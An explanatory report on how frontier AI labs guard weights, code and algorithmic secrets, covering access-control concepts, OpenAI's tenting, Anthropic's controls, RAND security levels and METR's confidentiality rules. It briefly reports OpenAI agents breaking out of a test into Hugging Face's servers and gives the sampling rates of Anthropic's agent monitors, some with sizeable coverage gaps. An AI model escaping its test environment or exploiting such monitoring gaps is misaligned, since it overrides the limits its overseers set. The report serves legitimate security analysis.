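# Secrecy and information security at frontier AI labs, and how well staff understand who has access to what

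## What AI labs keep secret and how access works

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Google's lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and China has several labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies hold information that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want, but they also have to let thousands of employees, contractors and, increasingly, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) work close to it every day. Information security means protecting that information from theft while still letting staff do their jobs.

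A lab can close only the routes to its secrets that somebody there knows about, so its security depends partly on how well executives, heads of research and heads of security know those routes. Nobody has published a direct measurement of this knowledge at any frontier lab. The indirect evidence comes from company rules, testimony, court records, accidents, break-ins and research on other kinds of organisation. Most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs. A lab with no publicly known breach may have had none, failed to detect one or kept one secret.

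### What the labs protect

The most valuable item is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training gradually adjusts the billions of weights in a large model, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anyone with a copy and enough of the right hardware can run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, says the developer puts in months of engineering and millions of dollars' worth of computing, while a competitor with a stolen copy can run it, modify it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on outside testing of AI systems, puts the training cost of commercial models higher, at tens of millions of dollars.

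Rival companies would want weights for that reason, and states would also want them for military and intelligence use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. The top item on the resulting list was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to the labs, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. But others share their concern, and RAND, the American research institute, had already published a long study in 2024 of what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers.

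The theft of a model would harm the public as well as the lab. A lab can refuse dangerous requests to a model it runs and ban the people who make them, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless", because users can strip them out. The same would be true of a stolen model. Models are harder to protect once they are in service. *CloakLM* notes that copies then sit on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places, and stay the same across millions of requests.

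Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, including its architecture (the layout of the network). Better methods raise performance without more computing power or data, so a rival who learns one saves money on every later model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. Algorithmic secrets are also easier to take, because a method that took a team a year to find may fit into a paragraph, and a researcher who changes employer will remember it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights, and *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden backdoors in models, calls the field "significantly underdeveloped". The latter paper also describes a non-commercial risk. Labs use algorithms to filter poisoned material (text that someone has planted to corrupt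 a model) out of their training data, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can write material that gets past it. Labs also keep the training data itself private, partly because it is expensive to collect, especially when people have to rate a model's answers.

Source code is the human-readable text of a lab's programs, including training software, products and internal tools. Competitors could search it for shortcuts and attackers for flaws. It overlaps with the algorithmic secrets because training code spells out the training method. Many companies keep most of their code in a single store, called a monorepo, so one permission can give access to much of it. The usual legal protection is trade secrecy. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, gives the American test: the information must not be generally known, it must have economic value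 because it is not known, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Information that anyone can readily find out does not qualify. Access control matters legally because a lab that lets everyone read everything may have trouble persuading a judge that it took reasonable precautions.

Product plans interest competitors, journalists and investors. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public in March 2026. Drafts among them described an unreleased model, its cautious rollout and its high running costs. A leak like this mainly spoils the timing and surprise of a launch, so the harm fades once the product is out.

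Leaks of customer data differ from leaks of a lab's own secrets because they harm people outside the lab. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, took the names, email addresses, rough locations and browser types of some developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. According to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*, no passwords or payment details were taken, but OpenAI warned that the data could help criminals write convincing fraudulent messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced a review of its other suppliers.

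An archive of internal chats and emails contains parts of all the other assets, along with candid opinions, legal advice and the occasional password, so spies, litigants and reporters all want access to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts for some 30 governments and international bodies, mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the known breaches at leading AI companies.

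Thieves often target credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to everything else. Security engineers also call these "secrets", which makes breach notices confusing. In October 2026 intruders twice got into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company linked the attack to a wider wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack an organisation's access to AI models and resell it. Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

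### How access control works

A request to open a protected file has to pass two checks. Authentication confirms who is making the request. For example, an engineer types a password and touches a hardware key to prove that she owns the account. Authorisation determines whether that account is allowed to read the file, change it, or do neither.

The Fireworks intrusion shows how a thief can get through even when both checks work as designed. Uber, a Fireworks customer, had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. The intruder entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read drivers' licence data, which the account had permission to read. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), an analysis by a security engineer, reports that Uber's alerts never fired. Figures in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* total 7,870 people affected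 in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island.

Administrators at large companies put people into groups, such as "pretraining team", and give permissions to the group instead of deciding file by file and person by person who may read what. Groups can contain other groups. A role is a set of permissions that goes with a job, such as database administrator, and whoever takes the job receives the whole set. Programs also need access, so they get service accounts, which are identities that belong to software instead of a person. The system that fetches a lab's code every night to test it would have one. It proves its identity with a credential, a string of characters, and anyone who can read the string can act as the program.

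Permissions tend to pile up because people often ask for access, usually in a hurry, but rarely ask to have it removed. Standing access is permission that stays in force until someone removes it, whether or not anyone still needs it. An engineer who helped another team for two weeks in spring can often still open its files in autumn. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Few people object to this rule in principle, but it is hard to apply to research, which is unpredictable. A scientist chasing an odd result may need six repositories (stores of code) that she has never opened before, and every refusal means a form and a wait. Some labs go further than least privilege and compartmentalise, which means restricting each project's secrets to people admitted to that project.

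The Fireworks dates show the consequences of removing access slowly. The company found misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began containing it. According to David's timeline, somebody used compromised credentials to access Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber cut the connection on 9 October, when its supplier told it what had happened.

AI agents make it harder to track who has access to what. An agent often has the permissions of the employee who started it or of a service account, and it can open files much faster than a person. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all their proposals, ahead of hardware protection for weights.

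### Granted, effective and used access

"Who has access to this?" sounds like one question, but an honest answer depends on which kind of access the speaker means.

Granted access is what the permission lists allow a person or program to open. Effective access is everything that person or program can actually reach, including through group membership, shared credentials and connected systems. Used access is what the person or program has opened, according to the logs.

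An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a lab keeps the training code for its next model in one repository, and the permission list names 300 engineers and a group. That group contains another group, added long ago for a joint project, whose 120 members are not among the 300. A service account for automated testing can also read the repository, and its credential is in a configuration file on a different system, where 60 more people can see it.

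| Route to the repository | People it adds | Running total | Where a reviewer would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on the permission list | 300 | 300 | On the list |
| Group nested inside a listed group | 120 | 420 | In the membership of the inner group |
| Readable service credential | 60 | 480 | In the permissions of another system |

The true number is 480, which is 60% more than the list shows. Put the other way round, a manager who answers "300" has overlooked three of every eight people who could open the code. (The sum assumes that nobody appears twice. In a real company the groups would overlap, and a reviewer would have to count people instead of adding up the sizes of groups.)

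Software can find the 120 by expanding every group until only individuals remain, and an attentive administrator could do the same by hand. The 60 are harder to find because they do not appear in the repository's permissions. Someone must know that the credential exists, know where copies of it are stored, and then check who can read each of those places. Computer scientists have formally studied what a person could eventually reach through indirect routes like this since the 1970s.

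Suppose also, in this invented example, that logs from the past three months show 90 engineers and the testing account opening the repository thousands of times. Used access is then far smaller than granted access, and someone applying least privilege would ask why the other 210 people on the list need it. But if one of the 60 had used the service credential to copy the code, the copying would look like the testing account's normal nightly activity in the logs.

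Real cases follow the same pattern. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area with records of its coding agents' work. The records contained live credentials that nobody had blanked out. By Cursor's account, as David relates it, these credentials led to Cursor's marketplace serving a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for about 11 hours on 29 October. The key to one storage area had therefore given effective access to software on other people's computers.

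Models can also expose secrets to staff who lack access to the original material. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes a hypothetical trading firm whose teams keep their algorithms from one another. The firm trains a code-completion model on all of its code and gives the model to every employee. If the model has memorised one team's algorithm, a member of another team may get it by starting to type a similar line, even though nobody's permissions have changed. AI labs train models as their main business and use them in-house, so this problem is plausibly significant for them.

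"Understanding the access structure" can therefore mean knowing any of the three. A head of security may know exactly who is approved for a project without knowing who could open its files. Which kind matters depends on the task. Someone approving a new joiner needs the permission list. After a leak, investigators need effective access to identify everyone who could have done it, and used access to narrow that group. In the invented lab, investigators who started from the permission list would miss 180 possible sources and might settle on the wrong person.

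### Why secrecy is contested

Modern AI grew out of university research, where people made their names by publishing, and the transformer, the architecture beneath today's language models, appeared in an open paper in 2017. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that developers now hold back more and more of their methods for commercial reasons. Secrecy protects their investment and may keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, but it also slows work down. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recalls an early argument among legal scholars that companies which hide their projects duplicate one another's work, and secrecy between teams can cause the same problem within a single firm. Secrecy also hides risks from outsiders. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report, lists companies' economic incentives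 among the obstacles to transparency. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explores testing arrangements in which neither the developer nor the evaluator has to reveal its secrets to the other.

The most public dispute is over whether to publish model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that some models are too dangerous to release. Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, and the chipmaker Nvidia reply that openness spreads both innovation and the means of defence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. *After Hugging Face was attacked by AI agents*, in the Indian Express, reports that Hugging Face's engineers first turned to an Anthropic model, whose safeguards wrongly flagged the request as an attack, and then locked the agents out with the help of an open Chinese model. The incident is a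 fair argument for having open models available. But the dispute matters less to security inside a lab than either side suggests, because a company that publishes its weights still has to protect customer data, unreleased work and private messages.

### The record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Their finding doesn't cover leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately. In March 2023, for instance, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers.

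Intruders have since reached at least parts of some models at Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others. In its November 2026 update on the October intrusions, Fireworks said it had found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, as quoted by TechRadar. David describes the last item as incomplete model weights. Fireworks is not a frontier lab, and an incomplete set of weights will not normally run as the original did. The finding still appears to hold for the frontier labs, since no public confirmation had emerged by early December 2026 that anyone had stolen their weights.

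Distillation is a separate matter, though politicians and commentators often call it theft. It means training one model on another's answers, so the copier needs only an account with the service, not access to the weights. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface as early as 2024. Tighter internal permissions would not have prevented this.

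The clean record offers some comfort, perhaps, since a criminal who had stolen a leading model would probably try to sell it, and buyers talk. But a theft enters the record only if the lab notices it and somebody makes it public. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab would learn of the copy from a ransom demand, from the model turning up elsewhere, or from its own logs. A state that wanted the model for its own use would have no reason to demand a ransom or publish anything, so the lab would have to rely on its logs. Those help only if the lab recorded the right events and somebody knew what normal traffic looked like. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and say that some of the remedies, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

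## The rules labs set for confidentiality and access

Labs set rules on who may open which files, what to log and how much data can leave their networks. Anthropic publishes a fair amount about these rules, and OpenAI publishes rather less. OpenAI's best-known rules became public through a newspaper.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on unnamed people close to OpenAI, described a system of "tenting" at the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the story, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), employees can see a project's code and data only after OpenAI has admitted them to that project, or "read them in". The company had already applied the system in 2024 to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The rule also covered speech. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only people cleared for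 o1, codenamed "Strawberry", could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Restricting speech makes sense for algorithmic secrets because staff can share them in conversation, which access logs don't record.

OpenAI also put fingerprint readers on some rooms, so that a borrowed badge wouldn't be enough to get in. It kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, so a thief would need to reach them in person. Its other internal systems could connect to outside networks only if somebody had approved the connection. This rule, known as deny-by-default, stops a malicious program on an internal server from sending data to an attacker.

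McKay dates the first changes to the summer of 2024 and says they sped up after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected was built by distillation. Tenting could hinder an employee who is about to join a rival or reports to a foreign government, but it would not stop distillation. OpenAI also tightened its staff vetting in the same period. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the data company Palantir, to run its security, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board.

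Some staff found the arrangement close to unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. If a tent has a single boundary, the lab can't give an engineer the one dataset she needs without giving her access to the whole project, and refusing her slows the work. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to only the particular things they needed.

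The looser version is closer to least privilege but takes more administration. A lab with five projects and one boundary around each has five membership lists to maintain. If it splits every project into six parts, it has thirty lists, and somebody must remember to remove people from all of them. The published accounts don't cover who approves admissions to a tent at OpenAI or whether membership expires.

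A tent also protects only the work put inside it. In November 2026 former OpenAI employees complained to Reuters about how much of the company's work anyone with access to its code could see. OpenAI replied, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, that it keeps its most sensitive developments in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its monorepo contains neither all of its code nor any model weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company may guard its next flagship model closely while leaving much useful but less famous work in the monorepo.

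### Anthropic's published controls

Anthropic's main public document on the subject is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, introduced in 2023. Since February 2026 the policy has also required Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. The first report, published that month, lists ten notable controls on model weights. They are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection for the company's stronger models.

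Two-person approval is the control that affects staff most directly. An employee who wants access to weights must get a second employee to agree, so one dishonest person or one stolen account should not be enough. Under the company's October 2024 plans, recorded in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), access would be temporary and as narrow as the task allowed, and the person asking would need a written justification and a hardware key.

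Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model fills two terabytes. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second would move the file in under half an hour, but one capped at a hundred megabits a second would need nearly two days, which gives the security team time to notice. Another control stops anyone from copying weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

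Several controls protect against the use of stolen credentials. Staff log in with hardware keys, which don't work on fake login pages. Only devices that Anthropic manages can connect to systems holding weights, and privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Sensitive systems also reject valid credentials used from unapproved network locations, a rule aimed at thefts like the one at Fireworks.

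The remaining controls allow only approved software to run on employees' devices, separate networks by sensitivity, and log activity centrally, with automatic alerts for anything unusual.

These controls are respectable, but most of them protect large files. A bandwidth cap that delays the theft of a model's weights by two days would not delay the theft of a page of notes on how to train it. Anthropic's 2024 plans did address such knowledge. The company intended to have several clearance levels and to restrict access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) by role. It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. The 2026 list includes none of these measures, but that may mean little, since it covers only "notable" controls and a company has good reason not to disclose measures such as fake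 weights. Some of the plans did go ahead. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in spring 2025 that the company had confirmed setting up a promised executive risk council and an in-house security team.

Anthropic tightened its rules again in April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity, and retired old configurations and shared services. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and their teams had to meet set criteria before going back. Most had done so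 by early summer. The company doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after the reduction.

### How much the logs cover

"Logging" can refer to very different levels of coverage, since a company can record everything and examine very little of it. Anthropic's figures cover its staff's use of AI agents, which it also treats as possible insiders.

In February 2026 an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents made for over 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read around 20 of the remaining transcripts. By August the monitoring was wider but uneven. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the second Risk Report, gives the sampling rates. One monitor examined 25% of the consequential actions taken through common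 coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. A second monitor covered all the reasoning text from the most common agent setups, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which central logs record all critical development work and AI searches them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The plan is tied to a future threshold at which AI can do the work of the company's researchers or has dramatically sped up progress. If the plan works, the company will know more about what staff and agents have opened. The logs will also be a valuable new target for theft.

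### Which insiders the rules are meant to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect model weights against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, and against "unsophisticated insiders". It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it describes a person's access, not their skill. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A careless newcomer on the training team therefore counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department with no such access does not. The company's claim to stop insiders covers only those with no approved route to the weights. Two-person approval still makes it harder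 for one researcher to act alone, but it is less effective against two researchers working together or one whose colleagues approve requests without reading them.

The number of people covered is debatable and could vary greatly depending on how the exclusion is read. A literal reading, based on effective access, might include workers at cloud companies who can reach the machines that process weights but have no authority to open the weights themselves. A narrower reading, based on granted access, would count only people with that authority.

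The exclusion was once much narrower. Until May 2025 the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the revision as minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The change may simply have brought the policy into line with what the company could do, and it is better for a lab to admit a limit than to promise a defence it lacks. But the policy no longer promised protection against any sophisticated insider, which could include a researcher bribed to steal a model.

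OpenAI's public account is shorter and names no exclusions. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) mentions access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, a threat-intelligence team and an insider-risk programme. It also says that outside specialists try to break through all of the company's defences as a determined attacker would. The lack of exclusions isn't evidence that OpenAI stops more insiders than the other company does, because OpenAI's post makes no claim specific enough to need one.

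### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security offers a common scale of security levels. It defines each level by the strongest attacker a lab should be able to withstand, and describes roughly how much effort that attacker could put in.

| Level | Attacker the lab should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
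| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 3 includes insiders as well as criminal gangs, because someone already inside needs much less money and skill than an outsider. Anthropic's defences are meant to stop the gangs but not the insiders with the most access, so by its own description it arguably falls short of a full level 3. Anthropic doesn't think anyone else is far ahead. According to ai.rud.is, the August report says that no frontier developer can currently stop both sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown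 software flaws.

Outside analysts have been at least as sceptical. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecasting scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, puts its fictional leading lab at level 2 in early 2026, an informed guess based on the security typical of a fast-growing technology company. Level 5 may be beyond any company acting alone. According to a summary of Anthropic's policy announcement at learn-anthropic.pages.dev, RAND considers robust protection against states "currently not possible" and thinks it will need help from national security agencies.

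Anthropic recommends something close to level 4 for the whole industry once models can stand in for rare experts in designing biological weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that can automate AI research, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", whom few corporate security policies treat as a possible attacker.

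But Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards by itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the older policy the company had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, since if a careful lab stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. This argument has some merit for risky products, but it is weaker for security, because a lab that protects its weights keeps them from thieves whether or not its competitors do the same. The argument does still apply to staff time, since engineers who spend a year on security are not spending it on the next model.

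The August report gives reasons to expect the task to get harder. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers benefit from better models sooner than defenders do. Anthropic also expects that, as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, some thieves will find stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

### Google DeepMind and the other labs

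Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 version recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, from about level 2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks to about level 4 for models that could automate AI research. The recommendations don't show which level Google has reached.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The embargo protects algorithmic secrets for roughly the period when they are most valuable, but it hurts scientists whose careers depend on publication.

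Under Meta's framework of the same year, the company would restrict a model that reached the "high" risk category to a core research team. If a model reached the "critical" category, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. xAI's framework aims to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", a standard that, much like Anthropic's, does not cover governments. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has published almost nothing. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn and required job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering its offices.

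In China, the known rules restrict researchers' travel more than their access to files. American news outlets reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Travel restrictions make it harder for foreign companies to recruit researchers or for foreign agencies to question them, but they don't stop a researcher from sending a file from home. Foreign reporting gives little information about the access controls at Chinese labs.

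### METR's confidentiality policy

The most detailed public account of day-to-day confidentiality comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has described its rules as of February 2026. METR is not a lab, but it holds labs' secrets because it tests models for several competing developers, sometimes before the public knows the models exist, and a leak would end that access.

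METR sorts its information into six levels, from public material to secrets known only to one project. The level appears as a prefix on documents and chat channels. When a lab provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is, and they call the lab "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on that evaluation can run the model or read its answers, and they work in a copy of METR's code that other staff can't open.

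New METR employees practice with a colleague who presses them with awkward questions, as an outsider might. The policy supplies stock answers and lists easy mistakes. For example, a meeting's title may show on the screen outside the room, or a bet on a public prediction market may reveal what an employee knows. A truthful denial may also reveal information. If a researcher readily says that METR has no access to one company's new model but refuses to comment on another's, the listener can infer that METR has access to the second. METR also asks staff not to say that no lab has anything close to a particular ability, because such a statement could draw on private knowledge of every lab.

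METR's technical controls resemble Anthropic's on a smaller scale: hardware keys, approved devices, approved software and central logs. Automated systems escalate alerts that aren't resolved within 12 hours. METR reviews access periodically, but relies mainly on granting and removing it correctly when people join or leave projects.

METR also logs slips and near-misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. The log matters because software can't detect a remark in a corridor, so the organisation will hear of it only if the speaker or a colleague is willing to report it. Labs that dismiss people for leaks may find such reports harder to encourage. METR is also far smaller than the labs, and a codename is easier to keep secret among a dozen researchers than among a thousand.

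### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff close to employee-level access. Reuters reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic had also encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company is creating three tiers of evaluator.

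| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object in public | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

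Accounts differ on what METR may see. Reuters wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture "will remain off limits". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News describe the same categories as material METR may have to remove from its publications, though CNA mentions only "certain" details of architecture. The difference matters because an evaluator who can read about the architecture, even without publishing it, can judge whether it makes a model harder to monitor instead of taking the company's word. Both kinds of restriction may apply.

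The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs' promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to hide. The objection to calling this access employee-like seems right, but employees don't all have the same access. Under tenting or a similar system, most of them couldn't see the architecture of an unreleased model either.

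*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, reports that METR's researchers used their access to examine internal data, interview staff and estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Companies would be reluctant to share such information with a rival. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison favors Anthropic, because it chose METR and banks can't choose their examiners.

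### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He gave security and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions) as the reasons. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy the company.

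Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the security work. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This closes some of the gaps the ten controls leave, because a researcher inside a sealed cluster has fewer ways to take a method outside it. It also makes research harder to share, which is the problem OpenAI's staff complained about. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was adding more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, so that attackers have fewer chances to tamper with a supplier's code.

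Amodei also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which he called representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Scanners count trivial flaws along with dangerous ones, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many remain. Still, many of these issues had presumably existed for some time before anyone at the company knew of them, while the published controls were in force.

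The delay is better evidence of intent than a policy document because the company loses time against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI has moved engineers to security as well, reportedly a quarter of those on its production systems in August, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

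### Written rules and daily practice

Nearly everything above describes what companies intend, and outsiders can rarely check it. Formal audits help somewhat. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II audit tests whether the controls worked over several months. Neither audit is likely to find an access route that the organisation left out of its description to the auditor.

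Labs occasionally disclose that their practice fell short of their written rules. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, in about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's rules required those filters on its stronger models for nearly all of that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

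In a separate lapse, a few contractors at the same kind of supplier exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip rather than its own logs. The company closed the route the same day.

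Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described the filters as a safeguard, although they were still off for tens of thousands of users when it was published. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, and Anthropic had to correct that rating in August. Staff had access to the company's systems and good reason to be accurate when they wrote the report.

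## What current and former staff say about security

Staff sometimes describe these rules very differently from the companies that wrote them. Nearly all of those who have spoken publicly about information security worked at OpenAI, and most had already left. A few gave their names, one of them under oath, while others spoke to reporters anonymously. Hardly any explain how they learned what they report, which matters because an engineer knows what her own account could open but usually has to rely on colleagues to tell her what other people's accounts could open.

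### The OpenAI monorepo

The broadest account is a November 2026 Reuters story about access to OpenAI's code, which NDTV carried in full. Five people complained that staff could see sensitive projects unrelated to their own jobs. Reuters calls them "familiar with the matter", so readers can't tell whether they were engineers, managers or security staff, or when each last had an account. Some of the concerns predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when OpenAI was far smaller.

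The five blamed the monorepo. Monorepos are popular because an engineer who improves a shared component, such as the program that loads training data, can update everything that depends on it in one step, and automated tests quickly show what she has broken. But she can do this only if she can read all of that code. In Git, the most widely used system for storing code, permission to read covers a whole repository, including the history of every change. A company can move sensitive folders into separate repositories, but shared updates and tests then work less smoothly between them. A new recruit who needs one folder therefore tends to get the rest as well, along with a record of what other teams tried and abandoned.

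For years the monorepo's size and complexity gave it some protection, and Reuters suggests they may have deterred some would-be attackers. Someone looking for another team's training method had to learn what the project was called, which version was current and how the parts fitted together, and asking a colleague would have invited questions. An AI agent with the same permissions can work this out and explain it in plain language. If a monorepo held 20 million lines, a person reading one line every two seconds would need more than five working years to get through them, while a hundred agents each reading a hundred lines a second would need about half an hour.

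Agents don't change how many engineers have permission to open the code, but they increase the number who could find and understand another team's method. If a thousand engineers have access, that number rises from a handful to nearly all of them. A review of permissions would not show this change. A head of security who accepted the monorepo as a tolerable risk in 2021 would have to remember why it was tolerable to notice that the reason no longer applied. Logs also become less useful, because agents open thousands of files during ordinary work.

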